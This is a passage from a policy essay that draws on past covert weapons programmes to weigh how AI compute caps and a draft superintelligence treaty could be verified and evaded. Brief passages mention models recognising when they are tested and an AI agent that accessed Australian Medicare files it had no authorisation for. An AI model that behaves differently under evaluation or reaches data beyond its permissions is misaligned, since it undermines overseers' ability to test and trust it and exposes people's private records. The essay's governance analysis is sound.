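At that rate, a programme would have about an even chance of staying hidden for ten years and a one-in-four chance of lasting 20. The five programmes stayed hidden for an average of 12 years, which would imply about an 8 per cent chance of exposure each year.

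These percentages describe past cases and are not an estimate of the risk that a new violator would face. Five programmes are very few. Even if they were a random sample and the yearly chance of exposure were constant, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 3 to 17 per cent, which corresponds to an average lag of 6 to 37 years.

The yearly chance of exposure almost certainly varied. Four of the five confirmations came between 1991 and 1997, after the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse and the end of apartheid, and both Iraqi confirmations depended on the Gulf War. A programme may face a small risk in ordinary years and a very large one after a political upheaval, so neither its leaders nor the states trying to catch them can rely on an average.

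The sample also leaves out any programmes that are still hidden. If there were two of these, each hidden for 40 years so far, there would be five exposures in about 140 years of hidden activity instead of 60, and the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 8 per cent to less than 4. Recent programmes also make the average lag look shorter, because one that began in 2016 can appear in the record today only if it was exposed within ten years.

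Selection bias can also make the average lag look too long, because historians write more about programmes that lasted, and a government that abandons a project after a private warning may leave little trace. For instance, American pressure ended South Korea's first attempt at a bomb in the mid-1970s, only a few years after it began. This bias probably matters less than the omission of programmes that were never discovered, but nobody has the data to compare the two.

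Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders often reveal their predecessors' secrets. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, he names only Israel and South Africa as slow to announce them.

Both reasons are weaker for biological weapons. A government gains little prestige from announcing a weapon that almost every state has promised never to possess, and it does not need a test explosion that foreign sensors can detect. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) notes that some countries formally acknowledged their biological programmes only after ending them, and that others still suppress information about theirs. Even a change of government may reveal only part of a programme, as happened in Russia.

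## What carries over to a rule that permits only tool AI

Two published proposals would keep the AI industry legal but ban some of what it could build. One would permit tools and discourage or ban systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. The other would stop almost all progress towards more capable general AI but let people keep using the systems they have. Neither is in force, so the weapons cases can only suggest what problems each would face.

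### Where the two proposals draw the line

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst dangers come from AI systems that are autonomous, general and capable all at once. A system that lacks at least one of these properties can count as a tool. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A program that answers hard questions on any subject is general and capable, but it takes no action of its own. Companies could keep selling both, and regulation would get stricter as a system came closer to having all three properties.

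Aguirre would cap computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to build a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a speed that would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. As of March 2025, no developer had reached the first cap.

Aguirre would also change liability law. A company whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even without negligence, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The company could avoid this by proving that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. He hopes most companies would then choose not to build such systems. He wants a licensing regime to follow, because he thinks liability alone cannot prevent a large-scale disaster.

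*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader halt. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at every mental task. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would also ban research that advances general AI.

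| | Tool-only proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | No separate limit | 10²³ FLOP |
| Reporting or approval above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Limit on running speed | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None |
| Clusters that must be at declared sites | No such rule | Those above 16 H100-equivalents |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few private individuals.

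The Biological Weapons Convention relies on purpose alone, but neither AI proposal does. Aguirre's comes closer because he defines a tool partly by its use under human control, though a court applying his rule would mostly examine what a system can do. The draft treaty separates permitted from prohibited AI mainly by performance. It limits the size of training runs, whatever the developer wants the model for, and then allows exemptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

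The draft treaty also contains a purpose test, since Article I forbids states to seek superintelligence. But Article II presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation has that aim. An inspector would therefore have to prove only that an unauthorised training run took place, without ruling out innocent explanations. This would make violations far easier to establish, but it would also treat a careless company as if it had been trying to build superintelligence. The treaty lets governments go beyond sanctions and disrupt a suspect project. After Al-Shifa, they have good reason to require an inspection before anyone acts on such a presumption.

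### Hidden data centres

At Tuwaitha, Iraq put its banned work in buildings that the inspectors could not enter. An AI treaty would face the same problem with AI chips or data centres outside its monitoring.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They think inspectors could prevent banned work at monitored sites, because they could cut the power as a last resort. They also think governments could keep new chips from being diverted, because so few factories make them. Finding hidden existing chips is harder, and they expect this to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

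Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size need large and unusual cooling equipment, while smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the test also assumed that nobody was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the builders deliberately conceal them, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

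This blind spot would affect the two proposals very differently. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each cap with all its chips running at full speed. Real clusters run more slowly, so the actual times might be twice as long or more.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
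| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A hidden site too small for satellites to recognise could break the draft treaty's limit within a few weeks, but would need years to break Aguirre's. This helps to explain why Scher and colleagues want every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be subject to inspection, and why Aguirre can accept less inspection. His proposal is one of two in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that include no measures for finding hidden sites.

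The higher cap is easier to enforce partly because it forbids less. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computation, unless quite low, probably won't prevent systems powerful enough to seriously damage society. He relies on liability and licensing to deal with those. A company that is open about its products might respond to such rules, but a secret state project would not.

Searching for small sites would also produce many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites would flag between 17 and 66 of the data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 500 to 1,500 of those above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would be of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants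 also draw large amounts of power day and night.

### Counting chips

Suppliers' records of growth medium helped inspectors expose Iraq's biological programme, and chip makers could provide similar records. Chip makers are far fewer than makers of laboratory supplies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

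Epoch AI, a research group, has already done part of the accounting from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

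It is possible to know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

The untraced share of chips, 22 per cent, is smaller than the share of growth medium missing in Iraq, and it is also weaker evidence of a hidden programme. The inspectors in Iraq had compared purchases with known civilian uses, so the missing medium pointed strongly to secret production. A chip without a known owner may belong to a firm that publishes little. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so untraced chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not as evidence that one exists. Many politicians failed to make that distinction about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

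Growth medium is also used up, whereas a chip works for years. A chip's owner can resell it, rent it out by the hour or switch it from lawful to banned work in minutes. Even with a perfect register of chips, inspectors would not know what the chips were computing, so they would need a second balance for computing time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Sensors would record how much power the chips drew, and inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done. They would then check whether the jobs the owner had declared accounted for nearly all of it. They could rerun random parts of those jobs to test whether the declarations were true. Engineers have not yet solved several technical problems, and the estimates would always leave some margin for cheating.

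The draft treaty would prevent the kind of unrecorded destruction that left Iraq unable to prove it had disarmed. Nobody could scrap even a broken AI chip from a declared site without supervision and a certificate. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Aguirre expects enforcement to need only a handful of large companies to cooperate. Chips could have built-in locks that report their location, limit which other chips they can connect to, or disable them until a regulator renews their licence. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Owners of older chips could also decline to install the software that such locks require. This is a strong objection to any plan with a low cap, but it matters less if only an enormous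 cluster could exceed the cap.

A government could also misuse chips it had declared, as Iraq planned to do with its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors stationed permanently at data centres would notice a seizure at once, but their governments might have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

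### Turning a tool into an agent

Some of Biopreparat's reserve plants may have contained nothing illegal in peacetime except the plans for converting them. A general and highly capable AI model that only answers questions could be similar, because its owner may be able to make it act autonomously without building a new model.

A developer can do this in two broad ways. One is to train the model further by giving it long tasks and rewarding it for completing them. The other, which need not change the model itself, is to add software that connects the model to other programs, feeds the results back to it and lets it carry on until the task is done.

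Aguirre acknowledges that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to have little ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what action to take. He also hopes that mathematicians will be able to prove, for instance, that people can always shut a system down. At present they can prove only simple properties of short programs.

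The draft treaty covers further training better than added software. It bans large amounts of extra training on existing models and requires inspectors to approve smaller amounts. But its definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A company could therefore add software that turns an existing model into an agent, with no training run for inspectors to measure. This gap is consistent with the treaty's aims of preventing superintelligence and keeping current systems in use. A tool-only rule would need to close it, because autonomy is one of the three properties such a rule restricts.

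Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to cross that line. A tool helps an employee work faster, while an agent may do the whole job. Aguirre thinks companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour, and notes that they informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

An AI company's customers may want exactly the product that a tool-only rule forbids, so the company could add one convenient function after another and break the rule without ever deciding to. The weapons programmes have no close parallel to this, since Biopreparat's civilian customers wanted medicines and vaccines.

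An inspector would find it hard to say when that had happened. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A test can prove that a system acts autonomously, but a system that fails the test might still pass with different software around it. Aguirre's liability rule would require the developer to prove that the system was safe enough to qualify for an exemption. That is more favourable to regulators than the Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test, but developers may not be able to produce the evidence.

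A developer may not even know what its own systems have done. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access in June to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was an accident, not a covert programme, so it has no detection lag in the sense used for the weapons cases. But if OpenAI had honestly told inspectors in July what its agents had done, its account would have been wrong.

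### Research on a few chips

Iraq needed large plants to enrich uranium, but AI researchers can do some of their most useful work on very little hardware. Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these algorithms with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ FLOP.

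That is half the size of the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, and a tenth of the computation at which a training run would need inspectors' approval. The hardware limits would therefore miss a lot of banned research even if everyone obeyed them. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size in the world.

Small experiments would not be enough for a secret project, however. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger systems, and some of the most valuable ones bring their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret team would eventually want a big cluster, and most big clusters would be under inspection.

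Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for previously unknown methods. A new method would suggest that somebody did banned research elsewhere, much as dust samples under the Additional Protocol can reveal enrichment that a state has stopped or moved. The check would fail against a state that had both a secret research team and a large secret data centre.

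Better algorithms would also weaken the caps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now requires 10,000 H100-equivalents could be trained in the same time with about 1,100 after two years and about 40 after five. Satellites can detect a project that uses 10,000 H100-equivalents, but one that uses 40 would fit in an ordinary office building.

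The Allies had to loosen their 1922 aircraft limits as civil aviation advanced, whereas regulators would have to keep tightening a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research, though they say such bans are normally a bad idea. Without a ban, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments could monitor them only by intruding on everyone. Aguirre also expects that his caps will need tightening or become irrelevant, and he sees them as a way to gain time.

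### Who might report a secret project

Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing a ban on AI research and ranks them informally by their benefits and drawbacks. He ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. He recommends anonymous reporting channels, protection against retaliation, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

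The weapons cases support this ranking, since people with inside knowledge helped to expose all five programmes. But Rafid al-Janabi, who made up the story of Iraq's mobile laboratories, was seeking asylum when he told it. Large rewards and promises of asylum would probably attract some false reports, so inspectors would need to check each report against chip records, documents or a second independent witness.

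A big AI project involves many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

A large staff alone offers little assurance of detection, though. Biopreparat had one of the largest staffs of the five programmes and the longest detection lag, and most of its employees could not have reported a violation because they did not know about one.

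Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors, and having them meet the inspectors regularly in person. This would have helped in the Soviet case. A technician who read that her company had declared 5,000 chips might know that the building held 8,000, even if nobody had told her what the extra chips were for. The scheme depends on the employer's cooperation, so it would work better in a declared company than in a secret state laboratory.

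### How far the weapons analogy holds

Concentrated chip production makes AI easier to police than biology. A weapons programme can grow microbes in fermenters like those in an ordinary brewery. AI chips have to be made in a factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for the most advanced ones is currently infeasible.

AI researchers are also harder to isolate than Soviet weapons scientists were. Many work for private companies, change jobs and travel, so they can discuss their work with former colleagues and leave a project that troubles them. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. A government that wanted to cheat could confine its researchers as the Soviet Union did, but their sudden disappearance from conferences and journals might attract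 attention.

A legal ban would probably deter most people. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on the most advanced research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Even if he is right, the remaining effort could be in the secret state projects that inspectors most need to find.

Other differences make AI harder to police. A trained model is as easy to copy as any other computer file. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching a state cut it up, but watching a company delete a model does not rule out a remaining copy. The company or a thief would still need chips to run a copy, though far fewer than it took to train the original.

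Secret projects may also need fewer people. The leading AI companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any human experts, so it would have few potential defectors, who were the most important source of evidence in the weapons cases.

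Short projects pose a further difficulty. If a secret AI project faced a yearly chance of exposure of about 7 per cent, or one in 15, as in the earlier example, the probability of its staying hidden for two years would be:

(14/15)² ≈ 0.87, or about 87 per cent.

A six-month project would have about a 97 per cent chance of finishing undetected. To have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a two-year project before it finished, inspectors would need a yearly chance of detection of about 29 per cent, roughly four times as high.

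These figures are only illustrations, and a large AI project might be much easier or much harder to find than a weapons programme. But the delays in detecting weapons programmes were tolerable partly because the programmes were slow. A detection method that takes nine years, as in Iraq's nuclear case, would be of little use against a four-month training run.

### Can verification work?

The most detailed case for optimism comes from Baker and colleagues, who consider activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

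- Security features inside AI chips would record what the chips had computed.
- Devices attached to the cables between chips would check a sample of the data passing through them.
- Sensors would measure the chips' use of power, and inspectors would compare the readings with the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
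- National intelligence agencies would search for violations independently.

The inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001 partly because drug companies feared for their commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues try to avoid a similar objection from AI companies by suggesting that inspectors could run an agreed test inside a sealed computer system. The system would release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail", and not the model or its training data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic. If the technique became reliable, AI companies would have less reason to refuse inspection than drug companies had.

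Technical verification isn't reliable yet. Baker and colleagues say that states could probably get round its three layers, which are security features in chips, sensors and cable monitors, until engineers make substantial progress. Existing chip security features have a poor record, and a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's in 2020. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and cable monitors would be easier to add to existing data centres, but engineers might have to make and install millions of them.

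The other three layers could start almost immediately, but they may fail together if a project has only a few loyal staff. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on finding somebody who knows about the project and will either talk or lie badly.

Some of the sharpest recent criticism comes from people who want strict limits on AI to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, argue that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". The IAEA was in this position at Tuwaitha. Koopmanschap and Barten say most existing proposals give more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding unknown ones.

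Scher reaches a similar conclusion about research and calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how hard it would be to enforce. He is unsure how easy verification would be, and he warns that governments could misuse the same measures for surveillance and political repression, a danger that grows as inspectors look for smaller clusters and individual researchers.

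These criticisms are much more damaging to the draft treaty than to Baker and colleagues' six layers, which cover only large-scale computing. A project with thousands of chips and hundreds of staff would leave many traces, and its managers would have to hide all of them. The draft treaty sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents and bans research that may need only half that. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only what is technically feasible with public information. They did not examine how China and the United States would check each other, or what secret intelligence might add.

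The optimists' biggest disagreement with Scher and colleagues' treaty is over how long verification has to last. Baker and colleagues think verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent the spread of a given amount of computing power or a given level of capability. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems, so that people could understand new capabilities and use them for defence before those capabilities spread. If defences took longer to prepare, states could also slow the growth in computing power, though Baker and colleagues call this costly. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades, because they doubt that defences would be enough against superintelligence. Inspectors who could find every cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents might serve Baker and colleagues' purpose well. To sustain a halt for decades, they would have to keep finding smaller and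 smaller projects, or the ban on research would have to hold.

Inspectors would also need a way to respond to uncertain evidence. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. In 1998 the United States went straight from a soil sample to a cruise missile strike. With AI, governments might have good reason to hurry, since a training run can finish within months, but many innocent data centres would also look suspicious. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, which could settle some of these cases quickly. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one in the treaty's governing council, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.
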